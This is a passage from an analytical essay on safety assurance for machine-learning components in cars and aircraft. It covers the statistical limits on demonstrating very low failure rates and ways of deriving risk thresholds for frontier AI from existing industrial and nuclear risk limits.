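The gap matters less while a driver is watching the road. A lane-keeping system can have a simple limit on how sharply it steers, and the driver can correct the remaining errors. Werling and colleagues suggest that one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours might then be acceptable, and a manufacturer can demonstrate that rate by ordinary road testing. Once the driver is allowed to look away, the permitted failure rate becomes so low that engineers have to divide it among components.

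Werling and colleagues have an interest in stressing the gap because they present a framework to fill it. Yu and colleagues, however, make the same complaint about ISO 21448. They cite a more general chain of causes that Putze and colleagues proposed as a correction to the standard, but say it also leaves open how to obtain the probabilities.

ISO 26262 also gives little credit for a vote between sensors. Engineers may use a lower integrity level for redundant channels only if each channel can meet the original safety requirement alone. No single sensor in BMW's example can, so the developers must build all three to the full level. Werling and colleagues would like a revised standard to tie integrity levels to failure rates, as IEC 61508 does. Redundancy would then get more consistent credit, but the safety assessment would depend more on estimates of how independent the channels are.

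### Aviation guidance in draft

Aviation regulators have not published a complete method either. Pai writes that EASA's March 2024 guidance doesn't explain how to derive performance requirements for a learned component from its allocated target, which measures to use, or which values to accept.

EASA has since begun making formal rules, proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025, which it describes as a response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency planned a further proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to each area of aviation. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft of its next guidance paper, which extends to advanced automation with no human present during the operation.

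In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) calls for a clear link between the evidence about an AI system and the aviation safety assessment. It suggests that regulators ask applicants how they make this link but doesn't provide a calculation.

A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing more detailed engineering guidance, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, but it is late. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked applications are due in June 2027.

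The standard's first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, according to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It also excludes functions above assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels, which rules out any function whose failure could be catastrophic. It would therefore cover a sign detector that backs up attentive pilots, but not a network limited to one failure in a billion hours. The first approvals may also be for systems that assist pilots. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, mentions warnings of runway overruns, followed by the detection of other aircraft.

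In the draft described in the slides, SAE International and EUROCAE equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. But they also treat a network in service as ordinary software, "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. These views are consistent if "correct" means meeting the threshold. A network that misses signs in 10% of images would then be correct if its requirement allows a 10% miss rate.

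The safety assessment must still account for the signs that such a network misses. Aviation's recommended practice for fault trees counts only hardware failures, so it would exclude them. Pai adds these misses to the tree as a separate event with its own probability, and acknowledges that this departs from convention.

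## Whether very low failure rates can be demonstrated

A network may meet its failure-rate limit even if no one can show that it does. The obvious test is to run the system for a long time and count the failures, and the time required is simple to calculate.

Let p be the probability of failure in each trial, where a trial may be an image, a demand or an hour of operation. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would be only 5% likely:

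(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one unit or 34 years for 10,000 units. For the European Commission's limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, 100 vehicles would have to drive day and night for 34 years without a death. A single failure raises the required hours by 58%.

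### The case against testing software

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose allowed probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is 10⁻⁹. At that rate, one unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 units on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

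Developers can try to predict a program's failure rate from how much it improves as they fix faults. Butler and Finelli did this with data on a program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take over 300,000 years.

Testing faster than real time helps only if the system rarely has to act. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second still needs 1.14 million years of testing, but one that handles a single input a month needs 16 days.

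Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. For an observer with no prior knowledge of a program that has run for T hours without failure, they calculated

P(no failure in the next t hours) = T/(T + t)

The observer can therefore give the program only a 50% chance of running for as long again without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 9,000 is 10%.

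Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence other than testing. If a development method has produced ten successful systems in a row and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next one falls short is still 1 in 12. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the actual program or surroundings. Combining such evidence with testing helps, but in their view not by the several orders of magnitude required.

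### The British limit of 1 in 10,000

In 1992 HSE wrote that about 1 failure in 10,000 demands was the best that anyone could justifiably claim for safety software in nuclear reactors. Littlewood was one of the advisers HSE thanked, so its judgement was not wholly independent of his. HSE argued that engineers cannot test every combination of inputs, and that hidden design faults become more likely as software grows more complex. It thought using several differently designed programs brought "useful, but not dramatic, benefits".

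An example in the same document shows why the limit mattered. The pumps that feed water to a reactor's boilers fail about once in 100 years, and the shutdown system fails once in 100,000 demands. The two would fail together about once in 10 million years, which HSE judged remote enough. A computer that failed once in 10,000 demands would make a joint failure ten times as likely, so HSE insisted that a simpler, hardwired system back up the computer.

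The limit is less severe for equipment that seldom has to act, such as an emergency shutdown system. Engineers could use the rule of three to support a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands by testing 30,000 demands without a failure, which they may be able to simulate quickly. But a pedestrian detector works continuously, so the same failure rate per image would mean several failures an hour.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on the debate. They had never proposed a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, though people often cited them for one, and they called the idea of one limit for all systems absurd. They were discouraged that requirements had become stricter without matching progress in testing. For example, a planned British reactor needed a protection system that would fail at most once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times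 stricter than Sizewell B's.

### Careful development instead of a failure rate

Aviation guidelines avoid the problem by setting stricter development requirements for critical software instead of a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

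Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators demanded a very low failure probability and then accepted evidence that couldn't establish it. Defenders of the guidelines accepted the same mathematics but concluded that, since nobody can demonstrate the rate, regulators were right to certify software without such proof. Some engineers who were dissatisfied with existing practice also opposed failure rates for design faults, because they thought demanding them wastes resources and tempts people into self-deception. That is a fair reason not to ask for a fictitious number. But regulators still have to decide which development practices prevent the most accidents, and Littlewood and Strigini found that the industry had collected little evidence on this.

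Careful development can also support a different claim, that a program contains no faults. A short, simple program might have none, in which case it will never fail however long it runs. That argument cannot be made for a learned component. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules it out for automated cars because their software relies on imperfect machine learning.

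Rigorous review is also much less effective for neural networks. Reviewers of conventional software can match each requirement to the code that implements it, but a neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers, and reviewers can't match a requirement to any of them. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains that training data take the place of a detailed specification. An instruction to "detect a pedestrian in the road" doesn't specify what counts as a pedestrian, how far away or how well hidden the person may be, or how many misses in a row are acceptable. Reviewers can still check the data and the training process, but the safety argument depends more on measured performance, which is hardest to establish at very low failure rates.

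### Test miles, simulation and fleets

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the same kind of calculation for automated cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that they used an American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that automated cars were at least that safe would take 275 million miles without a death, and showing a 20% improvement would take about five billion miles. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would need about 13 years to cover 275 million miles and about 227 years to cover five billion.

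Commercial fleets have since made it feasible to drive the first distance. Waymo had completed a fifth of it, 56.7 million driverless miles, by January 2025, and 3,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would cover the full distance in under two years. But a company gets this evidence only after putting the cars on the road, so the evidence cannot justify the original decision to do so.

Developers can test a system in simulation before testing it on the road. When Zhao and colleagues wrote, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million. If simulated miles were as good evidence as real ones, 10 billion without a death would support a claim that the system's death rate is 36 times lower than that of human drivers. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but warned that the doubt then shifts to the accuracy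 of the simulator and of the program that judges the results.

Engineers can save time by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and correcting for this in the result, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a lorry once in 1,000 hours, and the car fails to stop in 1 such case in 10,000. Ordinary simulation would produce one failure in ten million hours, but simulating only this situation would produce one in about 10,000 runs. If pedestrians actually step out once in 100 hours, however, the estimated failure rate is ten times too low. The method also can't reveal failures in situations that nobody simulates.

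### Testing the parts separately

Another reply is to test parts separately and combine the results, as BMW did with its three sensors. Butler and Finelli examined this approach for three versions of a program that vote once a second, each wrong once in a million votes. The vote fails at a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour if the errors are independent, but the rate could be as high as about 10⁻² per hour if they are not.

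Tests of the separate versions cannot show where in that range the system lies. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, they would probably not do so during a 100-year test.

In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so even separately developed programs tend to fail on the same ones. Two networks trained by different companies may likewise both miss a person in dark clothing. There is a stronger case that sensors working on different physical principles fail independently, but engineers still can't confirm this at very low failure rates by testing each sensor alone.

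### Starting from what engineers already believe

The rule of three does not use anything engineers knew before the test. Bayesian methods include that knowledge by giving each possible failure rate a starting probability and updating those probabilities with the test results. Few people could justify a complete set of starting probabilities, and when failures are rare, the choice of these probabilities strongly affects the answer.

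Conservative Bayesian inference requires an assessor to specify much less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues use, the assessor might say only that there is a 90% chance that a component's failure rate is at most one in 100,000 demands. The calculation then uses the least favourable probabilities that fit this statement.

Suppose the regulator wants 95% confidence that the component fails at most once in 1,000 demands. In the least favourable case, a good component fails exactly once in 100,000 demands, and a bad one fails just over once in 1,000, which gives it the best chance of passing by luck. After n faultless demands, the confidence is

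0.9 × 0.99999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.99999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95% confidence after about 750 demands, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. An assessor who started out only 10% sure would need about 5,200 demands.

Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for cars. To show that a car is at least as safe as a human driver, assessors need 69 million miles without a death if they start out 90% sure that it is a hundred times safer, and 476 million if they start out 10% sure.

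The result therefore depends heavily on whether the assessor has good reasons for being 90% sure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Without such a backup, 90% may be little more than a guess. The method also can't support a lower failure rate than the one in the assessor's starting belief. In the component example, no number of faultless demands would support 95% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 100,000.

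A failure also greatly increases the mileage needed. After one death, Zhao and colleagues' assessor would need 3.9 billion miles to support a death rate about 2.6 times lower than that of human drivers, while the conventional calculation requires 243 million. The assessor needs more because the least favourable assumption is now that a good car would almost never kill anyone, so even one death suggests that the car is bad.

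Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to derive worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure in future. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that the method has a further weakness, because vague records can make even a cautious claim too optimistic. They examine a monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the records show only that it failed once, enough later successes can restore the assessor's confidence. If the records also show which kind of failure it was, confidence can fall to zero and stay there, because a good monitor might make only the other kind of mistake.

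Assuming that each kind of failure has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵ makes recovery possible again. But no test could confirm a number that small, so the result depends heavily on the assessor's judgement.

### Weighting errors by how often inputs occur

Dong and colleagues estimate a network's failure probability from how it behaves around the test data as well as on them. They divide all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer. They then estimate how often inputs fall into each cell, feed the network random inputs from the cell, and add up the results:

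P(failure) = Σ (share of inputs in the cell) × (error rate in the cell)

They tried this on three sets of artificial data, in which a network had to sort points on a square into two classes:

| Data | Error rate on test data | Estimated failure probability | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

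These networks fail roughly once in 120 to 200 inputs, so the results don't show that the method works for failure rates of one in a million. The upper bounds are very close to the estimates, but they hold only if the method's assumptions are true. For example, Dong and colleagues assume that the network's majority answer is correct in cells with no data, so a network that was wrong throughout such a cell would get a perfect score there.

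Photographs have far too many cells, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into a few numbers, estimate frequencies from those, and test a sample of cells. To find rare errors, they use a technique that approaches failure in stages. If there are six stages, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of being reached from the one before, a few thousand inputs can be enough to estimate a probability of one in a million.

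The method can also reveal trade-offs. Training networks to resist small disturbances in their images generally improved the estimates, but for a wheeled robot that reads traffic signs, it also cut a standard score for detection accuracy from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large can make a network less reliable overall.

### Can test images represent the road?

Dong and colleagues assume that their data reflect actual use. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that image datasets rarely do, and that making them larger won't help. The difficulty is how the images are chosen, not how many there are, despite the paper's subtitle, "you will never have enough images". A random sample of 30,000 would represent 10⁴⁰⁰ possible images as well as it would represent a million. But people who build datasets don't draw images at random. They choose categories and fill them with pictures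 from the internet or their own cameras, and a larger dataset built this way can have the same gaps.

A test can understate a network's error rate if the test images omit conditions that occur on the road. Suppose a network makes no mistakes on a million test images, which suggests an error rate of at most 3 in a million. If pedestrians in heavy snow appear in 1 in 10,000 images on the road but in none of the test images, and the network misses half of them, the true error rate is at least 50 in a million. As evidence that such gaps matter, Goldman and Tsotsos cite image classifiers that did much worse on new test sets, even when researchers had collected the new images in the same way as the originals.

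They allow an exception for a hospital that keeps every X-ray it takes in a year. If its images change little from year to year, they can serve as a random sample for that hospital. A car company that saved a random selection of its fleet's images would be in a similar position, so "never" is too strong. Someone would still have to label the images correctly, and the sample would cover only places where the fleet already drives.

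Goldman and Tsotsos prefer to judge a network by how it reaches its decisions rather than by how often it is right. Their approach may reveal that a network recognises ships by the water around them, but it doesn't produce a failure rate to compare with an allocated limit.

### Tracing failures to their causes

Burton accepts that any measured failure rate is an approximation, because nobody knows exactly which inputs a car will encounter. He adds evidence about how failures arise, using a causal model. In this model, gaps in the training data or limits in the network's design cause weaknesses. Certain inputs trigger these weaknesses and produce wrong outputs, which become dangerous if later processing doesn't correct them.

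For example, if the training images include few wheelchair users, the network may recognise them poorly. If low sun then causes it to miss one and the tracking software doesn't detect the miss, the car fails to brake. Engineers can collect evidence at each step by counting wheelchair users in the training images, testing the network on more images of them, and measuring how often the tracking software detects a miss.

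This is better than a single test score for finding and fixing problems, and it gives engineers a reason to trust or doubt a measured rate. But a very low target still requires a precise estimate. Burton expects that for many applications, developers will have to restrict where or how the system operates before they can make a convincing case.

### When the road or the software changes

Test results also become outdated. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, give the example of a network that may miss at most 2 stop signs in 1,000. Showing this with 99.99% confidence requires the network to miss fewer than 149 in a test of 100,000 images from German roads. After release, that result may no longer apply if cars cross into France or if Germany redesigns its signs.

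Kläs and colleagues cautiously assume that the network fails on every image outside the conditions it was built for. If such images make up 5 in 10,000, the permitted miss rate under the original conditions falls from 20 to about 15 in 10,000. If they reach 20 in 10,000, no test result is good enough. With a limit of one in a million, a single unfamiliar image in a million would use up the whole allowance. Having the network issue a warning when its output is uncertain can recover some of that allowance, but developers then have to show how often the warning works.

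Software updates cause a similar problem. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death and the company releases a new version. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is certain the new version is no worse needs no further miles, one who is 99% sure needs 19 million, and one who is 80% sure needs 170 million. The last figure is higher than the one for the original car because the assessor has less reason to trust the new version itself. The fleet of 3,000 cars would take more than a year to drive that far, and by then the company might have updated the software again.

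Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues for releasing cars in stages, in which a safe record with a small fleet justifies a larger fleet for a limited period. This limits the early harm, but somebody still has to approve the first cars on weaker evidence.

### What each kind of evidence can support

The rule of three gives these limits if no failures occur. The amounts of testing are illustrative:

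| Evidence | Failure rate it can support |
|---|---|
| 3,000 encounters on a test track | 10⁻³ per encounter |
| 30,000 randomly sampled images or simulated demands | 10⁻⁴ per image or demand |
| 100 cars driving day and night for a year | 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| 10,000 cars in service for 3,000 hours each | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| One million cars in service for 3,000 hours each | 10⁻⁹ per hour |

Before release, direct testing can usually support failure rates down to somewhere between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶, depending on the unit. Strong prior evidence might reduce the amount of testing by a factor of four, as in the examples above, but that isn't enough to support a rate of 10⁻⁹ when testing alone would support 10⁻⁶. Simulation and separate tests of components can produce figures that low, but only with assumptions that the tests can't confirm.

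The chance that those assumptions are wrong can account for most of the risk. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong. Suppose an analysis puts a car's failure rate at 10⁻⁹ per hour, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is mistaken and the true rate is 10⁻⁵. The expected failure rate is then about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the calculated figure. Lowering the calculated figure to 10⁻¹⁰ would barely change the expected rate.

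## The case for deriving frontier AI thresholds from societal risk

Developers of frontier AI mostly use capability thresholds, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes as a proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues want developers to start by stating how much risk would be too much. For example, a risk threshold might forbid releasing a model that adds more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage.

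### Why start from harm

The main argument is that a risk threshold is more principled than a capability threshold, because an ability matters for what people, or the model itself, might do with it. A model that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, so we can't tell from this ability alone whether releasing the model makes the public less safe.

A limit on harm also makes a company consider people outside it, who bear much of the risk from a new model while the company receives the revenue. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compare AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies have to show that they meet it. Such rules often came only after a disaster. The United States, for example, introduced safety guidelines for federal dams in 1978, after several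 had failed. Rules to prevent a catastrophe that could kill everyone would have to be written before it happened.

Risk thresholds also let a developer compare dangers. Suppose it could spend $10 million either to cut the expected deaths from biological misuse of a model from ten a year to five, or to cut those from cyberattacks from two to one. Separate capability thresholds for biology and hacking wouldn't show that the first option would save five times as many lives. A risk threshold also leaves the developer free to replace a safeguard when a better one appears.

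Finally, outsiders can dispute a number once a company has published it. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, complains that no major AI company has published a concrete estimate of the risk that remains after its safeguards. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research group that warns of extinction from AI.)

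### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

The obvious objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues accept this, so they recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They don't want companies to decide only by comparing a risk estimate with a limit.

In an example with invented figures, a developer decides that its model may add at most one percentage point to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage. If 50 criminal groups attempt such an attack each year, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most about 1 in 5,000. Security experts then judge which abilities would give that much help, and the developer sets its capability threshold just below them. But if 200 groups make the attempt, a model that stays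 below the capability threshold could still reach about four times the risk threshold.

Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds a more direct role if risk estimates improved. Until then, the method shows the assumptions behind a capability threshold, which is useful even when some of them are wrong.

Another objection is that a company under pressure to release a model will produce a low risk estimate. A fixed limit stops the company from changing its mind about how much risk is acceptable, but not from underestimating the risk. Publishing a limit also means admitting that some chance of mass death is acceptable, and MIRI notes that an internal risk estimate would be bad press whatever the number, so companies have a reason to keep both the limit and the estimate secret.

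People also disagree about who should choose the limit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over a decision that requires democratic deliberation. On this view, talk of an arms race and of speculative existential risks has distorted the level of risk these groups consider tolerable.

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts tended to disagree that companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43), that governments alone should set them (−0.42), and that there should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67). Basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds scored 0.70 among experts outside the private sector but −0.08 among those in it, so the companies that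 would have to follow this advice may be the least convinced by it. Schuett also co-wrote the original proposal, and the survey included no direct question about whether thresholds were a suitable tool.

### Three trade-offs

Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs in choosing the level of a risk threshold, the first of which is between harm and benefit. According to MIRI, NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission, far more than a refinery would accept for its workers. The astronauts know the danger and think the mission is worth it, whereas most people exposed to the risk from frontier AI have had no choice about taking it.

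The second concerns what society must give up to reduce the risk. If a safeguard requires little sacrifice, society has no good reason to tolerate the risk it would remove. But if the only effective safeguard is to stop development, a strict limit could deprive society of all the technology's benefits.

The third is how to treat uncertainty. Suppose four experts put the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a million and a fifth puts it at 1 in 100. The median estimate is 1 in a million, but the mean is about 1 in 500. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the company meets it only if the median is used, so regulators have to specify which one counts when they set the threshold. The mean is more cautious here, but it lets one pessimistic expert determine the result.

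### Limits that people have proposed

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has argued that the risk of extinction from AI should be no higher than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards, and that people would accept a risk close to 1 in 100 million a year. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes this testimony, which he gave in December 2025 for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

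Interviewed by Whitworth (2025) for *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Russell started from nuclear power instead. He reasoned that if a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a meltdown is acceptable, the limit for extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, puts the accepted risk of a meltdown at 1 in a million.

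Official limits on reactor core damage are looser than either figure. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a survey of safety standards posted on the forum LessWrong, lists 1 in 10,000 a year for the United States and 1 in 100,000 for France. France's limit for a large release of radioactivity is 1 in 10 million. If extinction had to be 10 to 100 times less likely than core damage, as in Russell's argument, the American figure would give an extinction limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year.

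The factor of 10 to 100 is also hard to justify. Extinction would kill a million times as many people as a meltdown that killed 8,000. If the limit fell by the same factor, it would go from 1 in 10 million for the meltdown to 1 in 10 trillion for extinction. The comparison with asteroids avoids this conversion. It resembles minimum endogenous mortality, which also compares a new risk with a natural one, but it is less strict, because a technology that matched the asteroid risk would double the total.

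*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* shows how cautious other fields are, but proposes no number for AI. A European standard aims for a yearly failure probability of about 1 in 10 million for buildings such as concert halls. The target for American bridges is about 1 in 4,300 over a 75-year life, or 1 in 320,000 a year. Its author concludes that people should tolerate much less risk from superintelligence than from a collapsing skyscraper, but doesn't want regulators to demand "fake low probabilities".

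This is a good argument for an upper bound, since a limit protecting everyone should presumably be at least as strict as one protecting a concert audience. But the standard for concert halls is strict partly because builders can usually make a hall stronger at moderate cost.

MIRI cites a precedent for limiting a risk to all of humanity. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, decided to leave the project if the chance that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere was higher than 3 in a million. His limit applied to a single danger in wartime, whereas Russell's would apply every year. At Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year, the cumulative risk would reach Compton's figure after 300 years.

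### What the public would accept

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians that Noetel helped to run. Of these, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. Noetel calculates that experts consider AI at least 4,000 times riskier.

This gap is large whether the risk of flying is measured per flight or per year, but its size differs. The lowest forecast that Noetel cites is a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100, or about 1 in 3,750 a year if spread evenly over 75 years. That is 8,000 times the risk of one flight and 800 times the yearly risk of someone who takes ten flights a year.

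The questions about trade-offs are more informative. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives. If the catastrophe killed everyone and people had 40 years left on average, a 1% risk would shorten each person's expected life by 0.4 years, a fiftieth of the years gained. So those who refused either doubted the promised benefits or cared about more than their own expected lifespan. They may value the survival of the species separately from the number of years people live.

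Four in five respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%. Such answers are hard to reconcile with a limit of several per cent, but they don't identify a specific limit or show that respondents would accept a 0.5% risk. The questions were also hypothetical and asked in only one country.

### One regulator, two answers

Applying HSE's industrial limits to an event that kills everyone is only an illustration, but it shows how much one can derive from existing rules.

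If an event would kill everyone, each person's risk of death from it equals the probability that it happens. HSE's two limits on individual risk for the public, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year, therefore apply directly to that probability.

HSE's line for societal risk starts from 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths. Extended in proportion to eight billion deaths, it gives

(1/5,000) × (50/8,000,000,000) = 1 in 800 billion per year

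An event with that frequency would have less than a 2% chance of happening over a period as long as the age of the universe. The limit is 80 million times stricter than the upper limit on individual risk.

The two answers differ because individual limits do not depend on how many people share a risk. Suppose a hazard would kill everyone exposed to it in a single event. With 100 people exposed, the societal line allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of that event per year, the same as the upper individual limit. With 10,000 people, it allows 1 in a million, the same as the lower individual limit. For larger groups, the societal line is stricter than both limits, and the gap grows with the size of the group.

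The expected number of deaths shows the same difference. If eight billion people each faced a risk at the upper individual limit, an average of 800,000 would die each year. At the societal limit for extinction, the average would be 0.01 deaths a year.

Neither rule suits this range. The individual limits protect someone who lives near a plant from bearing too much risk for the benefit of others, and HSE assumed that society would survive the accident. The societal line is based on a single point, and extinction would kill 160 million times as many people as the accident at that point. If the line were steeper, so that ten times the deaths required a hundredth of the frequency, the limit for extinction would be about 1 in 10²⁰ a year. Existing rules disagree even about accidents with 1,000 deaths, for which Koessler and colleagues report limits from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year,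 all stricter than HSE's line.

HSE also intended the line for a single industrial site. Applying it to frontier AI would allow a worldwide technology only as much risk as one chemical plant. If AI counted as 10,000 plants, the limit would be 1 in 80 million a year, close to Russell's figure. But nothing in HSE's rules justifies choosing 10,000 rather than 100 or a million.

### Future people and large benefits

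Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. About 130 million people are born each year, so 10,000 more years at that rate would add 1.3 trillion people. If each of them counted as a death, the societal limit would fall to about 1 in 130 trillion a year. The individual limits wouldn't change, since they concern the risk to a living person. Counting future people therefore widens the gap between the societal and individual limits. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing someone's existence harms that person.

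Large benefits are a reason to tolerate more risk. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would save six million lives a year, as many as an extinction risk of about 1 in 1,300 a year would take on average. This break-even risk is more than seven times HSE's upper individual limit. Counting the 1.3 trillion future people lowers it to about 1 in 220,000.

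This calculation assumes that society must take the risk to get the benefit. If society could have a safer version later, it would lose only the benefits it missed in the meantime. On these figures, a ten-year delay would lose 60 million lives, or 0.75% of the world's population, so the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. The cut from 5% to 0.5% in the Australian survey would save 360 million lives on average if the catastrophe meant extinction. That is more than would be lost to the delay even if AI could prevent half of all deaths.

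### Comparison with expert estimates

Public estimates of the danger are much higher than most of these limits. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which doesn't necessarily mean extinction.

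Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, distinguished between such outcomes in 2023. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes his estimates for the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave a 20% chance that most people die and a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly damaged its future. Spread evenly, the 20% is 2% a year. Even if only one such catastrophe in ten killed everyone, the yearly risk of extinction would be about 1 in 500, or 20 times HSE's upper individual limit.

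Estimates for smaller catastrophes are high too. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a survey in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks. They estimated a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. Spread evenly over the five years, this is about 4% a year. HSE's societal line would allow an accident that kills a million people only once in 100 million years.

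None of these figures comes from a record of past events, and the disagreement is extreme. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of "doom" from very low, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and people mean different things by the word. It is still possible to ask how wrong an estimate would have to be before the decision changed. This table uses a 10% chance of extinction, spread over a century to be lenient:

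| Limit | Per year | Over a century | A 10% risk exceeds it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, upper individual limit | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 times |
| HSE, lower individual limit | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 times |
| Russell's proposal | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 100,000 times |
| HSE's societal line, extended | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 8 billion | 800 million times |

If the 10% estimate is right, the risk is too high under all four limits, and it would be even if the estimate were five times too large. The choice between the limits therefore doesn't matter by the test for harmful arbitrariness. Only AI's benefits could make the risk acceptable. If AI prevented a tenth of all deaths, a 10% risk over a century would still be expected to kill more people than AI saved. If AI prevented half of all deaths, the risk would be acceptable when counting only people alive today,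 provided there was no safer way to get the same benefits.

If a developer puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 over a century, the model would just meet HSE's lower individual limit but exceed Russell's limit by a factor of 100, so whether it is acceptable depends on which limit is used. The choice matters even more to an engineer dividing the limit among safeguards, because the permitted failure rates could differ by a factor of 80 million depending on which of HSE's rules is at the top of the fault tree.

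## The case for capability thresholds and marginal risk instead

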